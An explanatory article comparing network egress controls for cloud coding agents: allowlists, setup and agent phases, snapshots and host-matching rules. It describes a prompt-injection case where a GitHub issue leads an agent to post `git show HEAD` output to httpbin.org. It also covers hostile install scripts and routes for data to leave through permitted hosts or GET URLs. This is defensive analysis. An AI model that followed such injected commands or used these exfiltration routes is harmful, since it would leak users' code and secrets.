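# Network egress restrictions and registry allowlists for cloud coding agents

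## Why cloud coding agents have limited network access

A cloud coding agent is a program that uses a language model to edit code and run commands on a machine the vendor hosts. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent (called Copilot coding agent until spring 2026), OpenAI's Codex cloud and Anthropic's Claude Code on the web all work this way. A developer describes a task, such as fixing a bug or adding a test, and comes back later to a proposed change.

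While the agent works, its machine can usually reach only part of the internet, and sometimes none of it. Vendors restrict egress, the traffic that leaves the machine, with an allowlist of hosts it may contact, and a firewall or proxy server refuses requests to any other host. This policy, called default deny, is much stronger than blocking only known bad hosts, because an attacker can register a new domain in minutes.

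### From task to pull request

OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, the Codex documentation as of June 2026, describes a task in five steps. Codex first creates a container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs, and copies the user's repository into it. It then runs a setup script that installs the tools and libraries the project needs. Next, it applies the internet settings the user has chosen for the agent. The model starts work only after this, running terminal commands in a loop, editing files, running the project's checks and trying to confirm that the change works. When it finishes, it shows an answer and a diff, a line-by-line view of the changes, and the user can open a pull request, a request to merge the changes into the project after review.

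The setup phase is everything that happens before the model starts running commands, and the agent phase is the loop in which it runs them. Network access can be on in one phase and off in the other.

The other two products work in much the same way. According to Anthropic's autumn 2026 description, a hosted session clones the repository into a virtual machine, runs a setup script if there is one, sets the internet access, does the work and pushes a branch to GitHub for the user to review. Copilot can explore the code, make changes and run tests in a temporary environment that runs on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs, according to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*. A Copilot session on GitHub.com opens a pull request only if the user asks for one, according to GitHub's *Research, plan, and iterate on code changes with Copilot cloud agent*, but a task that arrives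 through an integration such as Slack or Jira goes straight to a pull request.

For most of a cloud session, nobody needs to be watching. GitHub caps a Copilot session at 59 minutes, and an Anthropic session keeps running after the user closes the browser tab. This changes which safeguards are practical. On a developer's own computer, Claude Code by default asks permission before it modifies anything or runs most commands. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that people who click "approve" all day stop reading what they approve, and that it is better to set boundaries in advance and let the agent work freely inside them, an approach called sandboxing. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use, but this figure doesn't measure how many attacks the boundaries stop. The cloud product has no manual approval mode, so it relies more on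 these boundaries.

### What the agent needs the network for

The agent first needs the code, which is usually on GitHub, so vendors treat this connection as a special case. GitHub stated in August 2026 that Copilot's firewall always allows connections to the hosts Copilot uses to interact with GitHub. Anthropic routes GitHub operations in its hosted sessions through a dedicated proxy that works at any network level the user sets. An agent with no general internet access can therefore still clone a repository and push a branch.

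Nearly all modern projects rely on packages that other people wrote. A package manager downloads them from a package registry, which is a public or private server. The best-known public registries are npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. A fresh machine has none of the project's packages, and until they are installed, the tests generally won't run and the agent can't check its own work. Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web* (2025), which introduced the product, gives downloading npm packages to run tests and validate changes as its example of a useful network permission. Anthropic warns that if the setup script can't reach the registry, the session may fail to start, or start without whatever the script was meant to install.

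Some packages also contain an install script, a set of commands that the package manager runs during installation, for example to compile a component for the current machine. Installing a package can therefore run a stranger's code before anyone calls a function in it.

In the original design of Codex, described in OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), the agent could use only the code from the user's repositories and the dependencies that the setup script had installed, with no access to websites, APIs or other services. This works well for fixing a bug in existing code, but badly when the task needs something the setup script didn't fetch, such as a newer version of a library or a package whose usefulness becomes clear only halfway through. The agent may also need documentation that is newer than the model's training data.

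Documentation is harder to allowlist than packages. A short list of registries covers most package downloads, but the manuals for those packages are spread across thousands of websites. Reading them also exposes the agent to text from people the user doesn't know.

### Data going out

Exfiltration means sending code, passwords or other private data to an outside party. It can happen without an attacker, and GitHub lists "unexpected behavior from Copilot" as one cause alongside malicious instructions. Attackers usually use prompt injection, where they hide instructions in text that the agent reads and the agent follows them. A language model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which instructions it should follow.

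OpenAI's *Agent internet access* (as of May 2026) gives an example of such a leak. A user asks Codex to fix a GitHub issue and gives a link to it. The issue, titled "Bug with script", reports that a certain command causes a 404 error and asks the reader to run it and provide the output. The command uses `git show HEAD` to print the most recent commit, then pipes that text into `curl`, a standard tool for web requests, which posts it to an address on httpbin.org. Codex fetches the issue and runs the command, as a developer reproducing a bug might, and this sends the commit to that address. OpenAI describes the loss as the last commit message, but `git show` by default also prints the lines of code that the commit changed, so the real leak would be larger.

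Nothing in the example looks like an attack on a computer. No malware or stolen password is involved, and running a command from a bug report is ordinary debugging.

A default-deny list changes only the last step of this sequence. The agent still reads the issue and runs the command, but `curl` can't connect to httpbin.org because the host isn't on the list, so the commit isn't sent. This protection works even if the model doesn't detect the trick, which is the main reason to limit network access as well as train the model to resist injection.

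Whether the POST request to httpbin.org succeeds depends on the user's Codex settings. It fails if internet access is off, or if the user has chosen OpenAI's "Common dependencies" preset, which doesn't include httpbin.org. It succeeds if the user has allowed unrestricted access and all request methods. Users can also block every method except GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which are meant for retrieving information. This would stop the POST even if a user had added httpbin.org to the allowlist, as a developer might to test a web client. However, an attacker could still send data to an allowed host by putting it in the address of a GET request.

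When the firewall blocks a request, GitHub Copilot adds a warning to the pull request with the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it (GitHub, August 2026). In the bug-script case, a maintainer would see that the agent had tried to post a commit to an unfamiliar host, and could look at the issue.

GitHub also tries to keep malicious instructions from reaching Copilot. It lets only people with write access to a repository set the agent to work, never shows it comments from anyone else, and strips hidden text such as HTML comments from issues before the agent reads them. Stripping hidden text wouldn't help against OpenAI's example, where the instruction is visible. If a maintainer assigns Copilot an issue that an outsider wrote, the agent may well receive the outsider's text.

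Vendors can also reduce what there is to steal. OpenAI says Codex deletes the secrets a user has stored for setup scripts before the agent phase begins. Anthropic keeps the user's git credentials outside the sandbox. But the agent needs access to the source code, which for many companies is the most valuable thing on the machine.

Vendors differ on how much confidence these restrictions deserve. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that sandboxing ensures that "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated". GitHub warns that its own firewall covers common scenarios but that sophisticated attacks may bypass it, and that users should not treat it as a comprehensive security solution. GitHub's wording is the safer guide, because an allowlist filters requests by destination and can't help when a permitted destination will itself accept the data. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison made this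 objection in *Codex agent internet access* (2025), as soon as OpenAI published its preset allowlist. He counted 71 hosts on it, any of which "might turn out to host a surprise exfiltration vector", though he still thought OpenAI's approach sensible.

### Hostile code coming in

Anthropic says network isolation should stop an agent from leaking sensitive information or downloading malware. OpenAI lists these risks too, along with vulnerable code and content under restrictive licences. GitHub explains its firewall almost entirely in terms of leaks. Its glossary defines the firewall as protection "against accidental or malicious exfiltration of code or data" (GitHub), with no mention of malware. GitHub's narrower focus is understandable, because a host list is much better at preventing leaks than at keeping out bad code.

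In the simplest case, an injected instruction tells the agent to download a program from the attacker's own server and run it. That server isn't on the allowlist, so the download fails, just as the bug script's upload did.

Now suppose the attacker publishes the same program as a package on npm, where anyone can publish. The agent's machine needs access to npm to install the project's legitimate JavaScript dependencies. Requests for hostile and harmless packages go to the same host, so a firewall that filters by host can't distinguish them. The allowlist worked in the leak example because the attacker and the developer needed different destinations. Removing npm from the list would block the hostile package, but it would also block the project's legitimate npm dependencies.

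An agent with network access can also cause harm when nobody is attacking its prompt. In its notes on a 2025 talk about Codex, the conference organiser AI Engineer lists the case of an agent that installs a malicious package without intending any harm. The speaker's top priorities were prompt injection and exfiltration, but according to the notes, the other failures matter even without an attack on the prompt. A human developer can make the same mistake, but an agent may make it on a machine where nobody is watching the terminal.

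So catching bad packages is mostly left to other tools. Copilot checks newly introduced dependencies against the GitHub Advisory Database, a public catalogue of reported problems in packages, for malware and for vulnerabilities rated high or critical, and tries to resolve what it finds before completing the pull request (GitHub). This helps with packages that have already been reported, but a bad package published that morning will probably pass. The check also protects the repository more than the agent's machine, where an install script may already have run while the agent was testing. If a company is willing to vet packages, it can go further and have its agents install from an internal registry that holds only the ones it has approved.

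Network limits can still help after a hostile package has arrived. Malicious code often needs to send data to the attacker or download a second, larger program, and the firewall can block the connection if it goes to the attacker's own server. The code can still do damage inside the machine, and later if a reviewer merges it into the project.

### How the limits came in

OpenAI launched Codex on May 16, 2025, with internet access disabled during tasks. On June 3, it let users turn access on. Announcing the change, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said "there are complex tradeoffs" and advised people to read about the risks first, as Willison recorded the same day. The documentation already included the bug-script example.

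A copy of GitHub's *Customizing or disabling the firewall for Copilot coding agent* from July 6, 2025 already describes a firewall that limits Copilot's internet access by default. On July 15, while the agent was still in public preview, GitHub released a settings page where users could add hosts to a repository's allowlist, drop GitHub's recommended list or turn the firewall off. *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) describes controls, released on April 3, 2026, that let administrators set one policy for all of an organisation's repositories or leave the choice to each repository.

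Anthropic released Claude Code on the web as a research preview on October 20, 2025. It restricted network access and let users set which domains the agent could contact. In *Claude Code for web*, Willison (2025) found it very similar in form to Codex and to Jules, Google's hosted coding agent. The product became generally available on September 23, 2026, by which time Anthropic called it cloud sessions.

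Default network access still differed between products in 2026. Codex kept the agent offline unless the user chose otherwise, Copilot allowed the domains on GitHub's recommended list, and new Anthropic environments allowed package registries and some other approved domains.

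## When the network is open: setup phase, agent phase and the defaults

Of six cloud coding agents whose vendors document their settings, only Codex works offline until someone turns the network on. Copilot and Claude Code on the web start with an allowlist. Google's Jules, Cursor's cloud agents and Cognition's Devin start with open internet access.

Even in Codex, network access is "off by default" only during the agent phase. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* (as of May 2026) describes a "two-phase runtime model" in which setup can use the network to install dependencies and the agent then runs offline unless the user has enabled internet access for that environment. In most of these products, an environment is a saved configuration for a repository that specifies the tools to install, the variables to set and the network policy.

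The argument for giving the setup and agent phases different network rules is that prompt injection is only a risk in the agent phase. During setup, the machine runs a script that a person wrote in advance, and no model is reading text from strangers. In the agent phase, the model chooses the commands, and anything it has read may influence the next one. The weakness of this argument is that strangers wrote most of the packages the setup script installs.

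### Codex: full internet, then none

OpenAI stated in May 2026 that Codex gives setup scripts full internet access. Codex can install dependencies without a script for projects that use a common package manager, such as npm or pip. For other projects, the user writes a script, which might install a type checker and then the project's packages. Like all outbound traffic, setup traffic passes through OpenAI's proxy, but the user's allowlist for the agent doesn't apply to it.

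Files the setup script writes to disk remain when the agent starts, so the agent can use the packages and run the tests without a connection. The script runs in a separate Bash session, so a variable it sets with `export` is lost unless the script also writes it to a startup file.

According to OpenAI, Codex removes the user's stored secrets before the agent phase starts but keeps ordinary environment variables for the whole task. A token for a private registry therefore belongs among the secrets, where the setup script can use it and the agent can't. If the user stores it as an environment variable, any command the agent runs can read it.

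### Copilot: setup steps outside the firewall

GitHub's *About customizing Copilot cloud agent's development environment*, as of August 2026, describes "Copilot setup steps", which a repository can define in a GitHub Actions workflow file with a single job. GitHub runs this job before Copilot starts work. The sample job for a TypeScript project checks out the code, installs Node.js and runs `npm ci`, which installs the exact versions recorded in the project's lockfile. The lockfile lists every package the project uses, including packages that other packages need.

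The firewall doesn't cover these steps. GitHub stated the same month that the firewall applies only to processes the agent starts through its Bash tool. GitHub explicitly exempts processes started in configured setup steps, along with MCP servers (programs that give the agent extra tools). A setup step can therefore download a file from a host that isn't on the allowlist, while the same command would fail if the agent ran it later.

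After the setup steps finish, the Copilot agent works behind the firewall with the recommended allowlist on. That list includes the main package registries, so the agent can also find and install dependencies itself. GitHub says this trial and error can be slow and unreliable, and may not work at all for private packages. Still, a Copilot user who has never written a setup file usually ends up with a working machine. In Codex, if the automatic install fails, the agent has no way to fetch what is missing.

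If a setup step fails, Copilot skips the remaining steps and starts work with the machine in its current state, so one broken download can also leave the agent without tools that later steps would have installed.

### Claude Code on the web: one level for both phases

Anthropic gives each environment one network access level, which applies to both the setup script and the agent. According to Anthropic, a new environment in autumn 2026 started at a level called Limited with "Allow package managers" checked, which lets the script and the agent reach package registries and some other approved domains. A July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* calls the same default Trusted and lists None, Full and Custom as the alternatives, and older guides to the product also use those names. An environment saved as Trusted keeps the same access and now appears as Limited.

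Setting this product to None makes package installs fail even in the setup script, whereas they still work there when a Codex user leaves internet access off. The agent then starts with only the tools Anthropic preinstalls, which include Python, Node.js, Java and test runners such as pytest, but not the project's own dependencies. Package installs also fail in SessionStart hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs each time a session starts or resumes. These hooks run after the setup script.

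Credentials also work in almost the opposite way from how they do in Codex. A user can store an API key as a "network secret", which Anthropic's proxy adds to requests for chosen hosts after they leave the virtual machine. The machine connects to that proxy only when Claude Code launches, so requests from the setup script never carry the key. The environment's variables also aren't set yet when the script runs, so any value it needs must be written into the script, where everyone who uses the environment can read it. Installing from a private registry that requires a login is therefore awkward during setup and safer once Claude Code is running.

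### Jules, Cursor and Devin: open unless someone restricts them

Jules runs code in a virtual machine "with internet access", according to Google's *FAQ* as of July 2026. The FAQ says users are responsible for the code they run, warns them not to commit secrets and to be careful with third-party packages, and describes no allowlist.

Cursor's *Secrets & Network*, as of September 2026, describes the risk more directly. Cursor's agent has internet access by default and runs all terminal commands without asking, and Cursor warns that attackers could trick it into uploading code to a malicious site. Cursor refers readers to OpenAI's explanation of prompt injection. Users can switch to an allowlist, with or without Cursor's default domains. Their choice also applies during setup, because Cursor prepares machines in background jobs that use the environment's network settings, according to Cursor's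 *Cloud Agent Builds* (autumn 2026).

Devin's network restrictions are optional. An administrator can attach a profile with an allowlist to sessions, and sessions without one run unrestricted (Cognition, *Security profiles*, autumn 2026). In April 2026, Cognition strongly recommended that companies hosting Devin's workspace themselves give that workspace internet access.

Cognition offers something close to OpenAI's two phases, but an administrator has to configure it. Devin's setup happens while Cognition builds a machine image, and an administrator can give those builds a looser network policy than the sessions, or no policy at all, even when the company has made the session policy mandatory. Cognition says setup often needs package registries that a strict session allowlist leaves out.

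The table gives each product's defaults, with the date of the vendor's documentation.

| Product | Date | Default setting | Setup phase | Agent phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex cloud | May–June 2026 | Agent internet access off | Full internet | No internet |
| Copilot cloud agent | August 2026 | Firewall and recommended allowlist on | Outside the firewall | Recommended allowlist |
| Claude Code on the web | Autumn 2026 | Limited, package managers allowed | Default allowlist | Default allowlist |
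| Google Jules | July 2026 | Internet access on | Open | Open |
| Cursor cloud agents | September 2026; autumn 2026 for setup | All network access allowed | Open (follows the environment's setting) | Open |
| Devin | Autumn 2026 | No security profile | Open | Open |

These defaults depend on the vendor supplying the machine. Copilot's firewall doesn't work on Windows or on self-hosted runners, which are machines an organisation provides for GitHub's jobs. Copilot won't run on these runners until an administrator turns the firewall off, and GitHub tells organisations to use their own network controls instead. Cognition also installs no firewall rules on machines that customers operate. It publishes the session's allowlist, and the customer has to enforce it.

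### What a saved snapshot keeps

Reinstalling everything for each task would be slow, so most of these vendors run the setup once and save a snapshot, a copy of the machine's disk from which later sessions start. Anthropic takes one when the setup script first completes in an environment, if it finishes within roughly five minutes. Every new session then has the installed packages, downloaded Docker images and any files the script wrote. The snapshot doesn't save running processes, so if the script started a database, each later session has to start it again.

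Changes made during a session usually don't carry over to the next one. A package that Claude installs halfway through is missing from the next session, and Cognition says changes made in a Devin session don't carry over either. Each session starts with whatever the last setup fetched.

The age of the saved environment depends on when the vendor last rebuilt it. Codex keeps a saved container for up to 12 hours, or less if the user changes the setup script, the variables or the secrets. Anthropic's snapshot lasts about seven days, unless the user changes the script or the allowed hosts. If Anthropic takes a snapshot on Monday and a library in it gets a security fix on Tuesday, a session on Friday still starts with the unfixed version.

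Jules has offered environment snapshots since August 2025 (Google, *Environment snapshots for faster tasks*, 2025). According to Google's *Environment setup* (July 2026), the user creates one by clicking "Run and Snapshot", and Jules reuses it for later tasks in the same repository. The document gives no expiry date.

Cursor rebuilds on a schedule but skips the rebuild if the default branch has no new commits and nobody has changed the configuration or secrets. New library releases on npm don't count as changes, so an inactive project can keep old packages for a long time. Cursor deletes a snapshot after 90 days without use, so regular use keeps it in place. If a rebuild fails, agents continue with the last one that worked. This is sensible for reliability, but a broken install may leave old dependencies in place without interrupting anyone's work.

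A task's branch may also need packages that the saved container lacks, because Codex builds the container from the default branch and only then checks out the task's branch. Users can add a maintenance script to install them, which Codex runs whenever it resumes a saved container, before it applies the agent's internet settings. Cursor also reuses the default branch's dependencies and, according to its *Cloud Environment Setup* (October 2026), leaves the agent to rerun the install command if the branch has changed them. This works with Cursor's open default, but a strict allowlist must include the package registry.

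Copilot runs its setup steps each time it starts work, so it downloads its dependencies again. This doesn't necessarily give it newer versions, because `npm ci` installs the ones recorded in the lockfile, which may be a year old.

Under Anthropic's rebuild rule, users probably can't reproduce the Codex arrangement of open setup and offline agent by running the setup script under Limited and then switching the environment to None. Changing the allowed hosts triggers a rebuild, and as far as the documentation indicates, the new setup would run under None and fail to install anything.

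### Upgrading a library by one minor version

Suppose a JavaScript project uses version 4.2 of a charting library, and a user asks the agent to upgrade it to 4.3. By convention, a change in the second number (a minor version) adds features without breaking existing code, so this is routine maintenance.

The agent first edits `package.json`, the manifest that lists the libraries the project needs. npm then resolves versions by looking up a library's releases in the registry, picking one that fits the manifest and doing the same for that library's own dependencies. It writes the result to the lockfile, downloads the packages and runs any install scripts. Finally, the agent runs the project's tests.

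With no network, as in Codex's default agent phase, the edit succeeds because it only changes a text file. Resolution fails because the setup phase fetched 4.2 and the machine has no copy of 4.3. The tests may still pass, because `npm test` runs the code against 4.2 without comparing the installed packages with the manifest. The user could end up with a manifest that specifies 4.3, a lockfile that still records 4.2 and a passing test run that never used 4.3. A later `npm ci` would stop with an error because of the mismatch. Rust's package manager, Cargo, would catch it sooner, because it resolves a changed manifest before it builds anything.

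Agents do carry on after a failed install. In *Codex cloud agent unable to install pnpm dependencies*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user quotes Codex as reporting, "The network issue keeps pnpm install from finishing, but I'll try running jest anyway." (pnpm is a package manager, and Jest runs tests.) Another user solved the problem by putting the install command in the environment's setup script.

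That remedy works for packages the project already uses, but not for an upgrade, because the setup script runs before the agent has edited the manifest. The user could commit the new version number first and have the setup or maintenance script install it, but then the user has done much of the agent's job. Under Anthropic's None setting, the setup script couldn't install 4.2 either, so tests that need the library can't run at all.

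By default, Copilot and new Anthropic environments allow roughly the registries and little else, and Codex offers a similar setting called "Common dependencies". With this access, all four steps normally succeed. npm finds 4.3, updates the lockfile and installs the package, and the tests run against the right code.

The remaining failures come from hosts peripheral to the task. An install script might fetch a compiled component from the library maker's own site. If that site isn't on the allowlist, the install fails partway through, and the agent can't read a migration guide there either. If the library comes from a company's private registry, resolution fails until someone adds that registry to the allowlist or installs the package during a setup phase that can reach the registry.

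With full access, no step fails because of the network policy. The agent can read the guide, and the install script can fetch its component. But the `curl` command from OpenAI's bug-script example would also work, and a minor upgrade seldom needs access that broad.

### What an offline agent phase doesn't cover

Suppose an attacker takes over the charting library's npm account and publishes a release with a hostile install script. If the project's setup script installs that release in Codex, the hostile script runs with full internet access while the user's stored secrets are available. Codex has already copied the repository onto the machine, so the script can send both the secrets and the source code to the attacker's server before the model runs any commands. Leaving the agent's internet access off doesn't prevent this, because that setting takes effect only after setup.

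Copilot has the same gap if the setup steps install the package. Its firewall would block an unknown server during the agent phase and put a warning in the pull request, but it doesn't apply to the setup steps.

In a new Anthropic environment, the install script would run under the allowlist. A connection to the attacker's server would fail, though data could still leave through a permitted host, and the user's network secrets wouldn't be on the machine. So Anthropic's default protects better during package installation, while Codex's protects better once the model is at work. Teams could reasonably choose different products depending on whether they worry more about hostile packages or prompt injection.

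If a hostile install script leaves files behind, the snapshot may preserve them, and later sessions would then start with those files on disk. On OpenAI's Business and Enterprise plans, everyone with access to an environment shares its saved container, so one bad install could affect a whole team for up to 12 hours.

Snapshots can also retain credentials. Cognition warns that its cleanup removes the secret files Devin created but leaves other files that setup commands wrote. If an older setup saved a password to disk, Cognition advises rebuilding from a clean base and replacing any credentials the snapshot may have captured.

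An offline agent might also influence what a later setup does. An injected instruction could cause Codex to add a hostile package to the manifest, though the agent couldn't download it while offline. If the user then starts another task on the same branch, Codex may resume a saved container, check out that branch and run the maintenance script with internet access. If the script installs whatever the manifest lists, it will download the package and the package will run, even though nobody has merged the change. This is an inference from the order of steps OpenAI describes. GitHub limits a related risk by using a setup-steps file only once it is on the repository's default branch, so Copilot can't rewrite its own setup for the next session unless someone merges the change.

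On some platforms, a network policy can also cover setup. Anthropic and Cursor apply the environment's policy to it automatically, and a Devin administrator can choose a strict profile for builds. A company that runs Copilot on its own machines can filter all traffic from those machines, including setup traffic, at its network boundary. OpenAI's documentation describes no way to restrict Codex's setup phase, so a careful user has to control what the setup script installs.

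## What the default allowlists contain and how entries match

Copilot's recommended allowlist has 216 entries, Codex's "Common dependencies" preset has 71, and the default list in Claude Code on the web has about 200. Vendors built these lists so that agents can install dependencies, but between a fifth and just over a third of the entries aren't package sources. A longer list isn't necessarily less strict, because one entry can cover a single server or everything a large company runs.

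The Copilot count comes from the German edition of GitHub's allowlist reference, *Copilot-Zulassungslistenreferenz*, as of August 2026. The Korean edition, *Copilot 허용 목록 참조*, had the same entries in May. The Chinese edition of OpenAI's page on agent internet access, *智能体互联网访问*, listed the same 71 Codex entries in September 2026 as the English page did in May. Willison also counted 71 in June 2025, so the preset may not have changed since its launch, although OpenAI promises to keep it up to date.

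The best full count of Anthropic's list comes from *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests coding agents under the kind of security rules that companies impose. Its adapted version of the list has 205 domains, or 202 without the three that belong to OpenRouter, the service used to reach the models. Anthropic has probably added a few domains since, because its autumn 2026 documentation includes entries that the benchmark's list lacks, such as `maven.google.com` and a wildcard for Cloudflare's storage service.

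### What the entries are for

The table sorts the entries by main purpose. The language row includes sites that distribute compilers and build tools, such as nodejs.org. Some entries could fit in two rows, so small differences between the columns mean little.

| Main purpose | Copilot, August 2026 | Codex preset, September 2026 | Claude Code on the web, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language registries and tools | 107 | 40 | 104 |
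| Operating-system packages | 26 | 11 | 13 |
| Container registries | 11 | 6 | 14 |
| Source hosting | 10 | 5 | 17 |
| Cloud platforms, storage and large vendors' sites | 22 | 5 | 20 |
| Telemetry | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| Certificate checks | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 14 | 4 | 23 |
| **Total** | **216** | **71** | **202** |

The top three rows are the package sources. The rows below them total 72 entries for Copilot (33%), 14 for Codex (20%) and 71 for Claude (35%).

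All three lists cover the main registries for JavaScript, Python, Java, Ruby, Rust, Go, PHP and .NET. They differ more on less common languages. For example, Codex and Claude allow hex.pm, the registry for Elixir and Erlang, but Copilot doesn't. None includes CRAN, the main registry for the statistics language R.

One install can also need several hosts, and a list may include only some of them. The Codex preset includes rustup.rs, which hosts Rust's installer, but not static.rust-lang.org, from which the installer downloads the compiler. Copilot and Claude allow both. Similarly, Codex allows anaconda.com, where the company behind the Python distribution Anaconda keeps its own packages, but not anaconda.org, which hosts the large community collection conda-forge. Copilot and Claude allow anaconda.org.

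For operating-system packages, Copilot's list covers eight Linux families, from Ubuntu to SUSE. Claude's list is mostly Ubuntu, which makes sense because Anthropic runs its sessions on Ubuntu 24.04. But builds of Debian-based container images usually need Debian's servers, which Davidovich and colleagues found blocked.

A container registry stores ready-made images of whole environments, such as a database with everything it needs to run. Docker Hub is the best known, and all three lists allow it along with GitHub's, Google's and Microsoft's registries.

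Codex and Claude both allow GitLab, Bitbucket and SourceForge as well as GitHub. Copilot's list has only GitHub's hosts in this row, so an install that fetches a library directly from a GitLab repository would fail on Copilot.

Copilot's allowlist includes 20 separate Microsoft storage accounts, `productionresultssa0` to `productionresultssa19`, where GitHub Actions keeps files that jobs produce. A wildcard for Microsoft's storage service would have allowed every other customer's account too. Claude's list, by contrast, uses wildcards for Amazon's and Google's cloud services.

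Claude's list is also the only one with many telemetry hosts, which receive usage data and error reports from running software. The version that Davidovich and colleagues adapted includes Datadog, Sentry, Honeycomb and Statsig. Anthropic doesn't explain these entries, though some development tools try to send reports while they run. These services are designed to accept data from outside, so they are an odd fit for a policy meant to stop leaks. Copilot's list has one telemetry entry, which collects usage data for Microsoft's developer tools.

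The hosts in the certificate row are almost harmless by comparison. A program opening an encrypted connection may contact the organisation that issued the server's certificate to check whether the certificate is still valid. GitHub's list includes the hosts that handle these checks, and the other two lists don't.

All three lists still include hosts of RubyForge, a Ruby site that shut down in 2014, and Bintray, a package host that its owner closed in 2021. Three vendors are unlikely to have added these independently in 2025, so the lists were probably copied in part from one another or from a common older list. These entries are harmless while the original owners keep the domains, but if a registration lapsed, someone else could buy a domain that agents are already allowed to contact.

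### Domains, subdomains and paths

Each vendor has its own rules for what an entry matches, and the same text can mean different things in different products.

GitHub gives the clearest rules for Copilot, using a fictional company called Contoso. If an administrator adds the domain `packages.contoso.corp`, Copilot can reach that host and anything beneath it, such as `prod.packages.contoso.corp`. It can't reach `artifacts.contoso.corp`, which is a sibling, not a subdomain. Adding `contoso.corp` would allow both with one entry, but it would also open every other company server under that domain, including any wiki or payroll system the agent's machine can connect to.

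An administrator can also add a URL, which is narrower than a domain entry. The entry `https://packages.contoso.corp/project-1/` allows that address and everything below it, such as `/project-1/tags/latest`. It doesn't allow other paths on the host, such as `/project-2`, other protocols, such as `ftp://`, or subdomains, which a domain entry would include.

Path limits matter most on hosts that many customers share. Google Cloud Storage serves all its customers' files from `storage.googleapis.com`, and the first part of the path identifies the storage area, or bucket. Copilot's list allows four specific buckets there, which hold Dart packages, older Dart releases, Go modules and builds of Chrome for testing, so a bucket that an attacker opened on the same host wouldn't match. Claude's list allows the whole host, and Anthropic describes no way to limit an entry by path. To apply a path rule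 to an encrypted request, the firewall has to see inside it, which is more complex than checking the host name.

A path entry does nothing if a broader entry covers the same host. Copilot's list includes `www.microsoft.com/pkiops/crl/`, which holds certificate data, but it also includes plain `www.microsoft.com`, so the whole site is open.

Anthropic says that in Claude Code on the web, a leading `*.` matches every subdomain. It doesn't say what a plain entry matches, but the default list strongly suggests that it matches only the exact host. The list has separate entries for `github.com` and `www.github.com`, and for `gcr.io` and `*.gcr.io`, which would be redundant under Copilot's rule. Davidovich and colleagues built their own proxy in which a plain entry also matches only one host, and `*.gcr.io` matches subdomains at any depth but not `gcr.io` itself.

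OpenAI's page on Codex cloud doesn't specify whether an entry covers subdomains, but the dependency preset suggests that it does. npm downloads packages from `registry.npmjs.org`, but the preset lists only `npmjs.org` and `npmjs.com`. PyPI's files come from `files.pythonhosted.org`, but the preset lists only `pythonhosted.org`. The preset also lists both `microsoft.com` and `packages.microsoft.com`, which would be redundant if subdomains matched. However, exact matching would block downloads from npm and PyPI, which would be much harder to explain than a redundant entry.

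Codex matches allowlist entries differently when it runs on a user's own computer. OpenAI says the optional network proxy there treats a plain entry as one exact host, `*.example.com` as the subdomains only, and `**.example.com` as the domain and its subdomains. If a developer copied the cloud preset into that configuration, npm installs would fail.

If a team adds `contoso.corp` to the allowlist in each product, Copilot can reach `packages.contoso.corp`, Codex cloud probably can, and Claude Code on the web probably can't. If the team wrongly assumes that an entry covers subdomains, an install will fail and someone will notice. Wrongly assuming that it doesn't opens more of the company's network than anyone intended, without causing an error.

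### Which entries are broad

Copilot's list has six wildcards, six entries limited to a path and two numeric addresses. The other 202 entries are plain host names. Four of the wildcards each cover a single package service, such as `*.pythonhosted.org`. The broadest wildcard is probably `*.githubusercontent.com`, where GitHub serves files from any user's public repositories. Docker's is the only large company's main domain on the list, although the list also includes `www.microsoft.com`, which is a big site.

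The Codex preset has no wildcards. Of its 71 entries, 62 are whole registered domains, such as `debian.org`, and nine are narrower hosts, such as `apt.llvm.org`. If entries also match subdomains, the preset is one of the broadest lists despite being the shortest. Its `google.com` entry would cover Google's search engine, Gmail, Drive and Docs, though a developer would mostly need Google for a few download hosts. The entries for `microsoft.com`, `oracle.com`, `azure.com` and `visualstudio.com` are similarly broad. PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex Securely Across Every Platform and Use Case* (2026), a guide from a security company, rates the preset as high risk and singles out `azure.com`, which an attacker can exploit because Microsoft's cloud customers run their own servers on its subdomains.

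The benchmark's version of Claude's list has 14 wildcards. Exact matching would make some entries narrower than they look, since `azure.com` would cover only one website, not all of Azure. But `*.amazonaws.com` and `*.googleapis.com` are very broad. The Amazon wildcard covers every AWS customer's storage and the APIs for most AWS services.

Davidovich and colleagues show how much a wildcard like this lets in. Their list blocked huggingface.co, the main site for sharing AI models, but one benchmark task needed a model from there. They found identical files in an older storage area on Amazon's cloud, which `*.amazonaws.com` allowed. For another task, they replaced a blocked database of protein structures with an archive copy, also on Amazon. These workarounds were legitimate, but they mean that a site's content may still be reachable when the site is left off the list.

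### Limiting requests to reading

Codex can be set to allow only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, and GitHub's and Anthropic's documentation on network settings describes no similar option. GET retrieves a resource, HEAD retrieves only its headers, and OPTIONS retrieves information about what the server supports. This setting blocks POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE, which normally send or change data. OpenAI describes it as one setting for the whole environment, so a user apparently can't allow POST to one host and block it for the rest.

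Most installs still work because package managers download with GET, but publishing doesn't because npm uploads packages with PUT and PyPI with POST. An injected instruction to publish the user's code as a public package would therefore fail, even though both registries are in the preset.

The limit also blocks some harmless reading. When git clones a repository over HTTP, it uses GET to list the branches and then POST to request the files. A package manager would therefore probably fail to fetch a dependency by cloning its repository, though the same code would download normally as an archive. Some APIs also use POST for searches, because a complicated query doesn't fit easily in a URL.

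Malicious packages and web pages with hidden instructions still get in, because they arrive through GET requests like any other package or page.

Data can still leave in the URL of a GET request, which on many servers can be up to about 8,000 characters long. Base64, the usual way to write arbitrary data as plain text, turns every three bytes into four characters, so one request can carry roughly 6,000 bytes. An API key would fit in one request, and 300 kilobytes of source code would take about 50. The attacker has to see the requests that the host receives, so the danger depends on which hosts are on the list.

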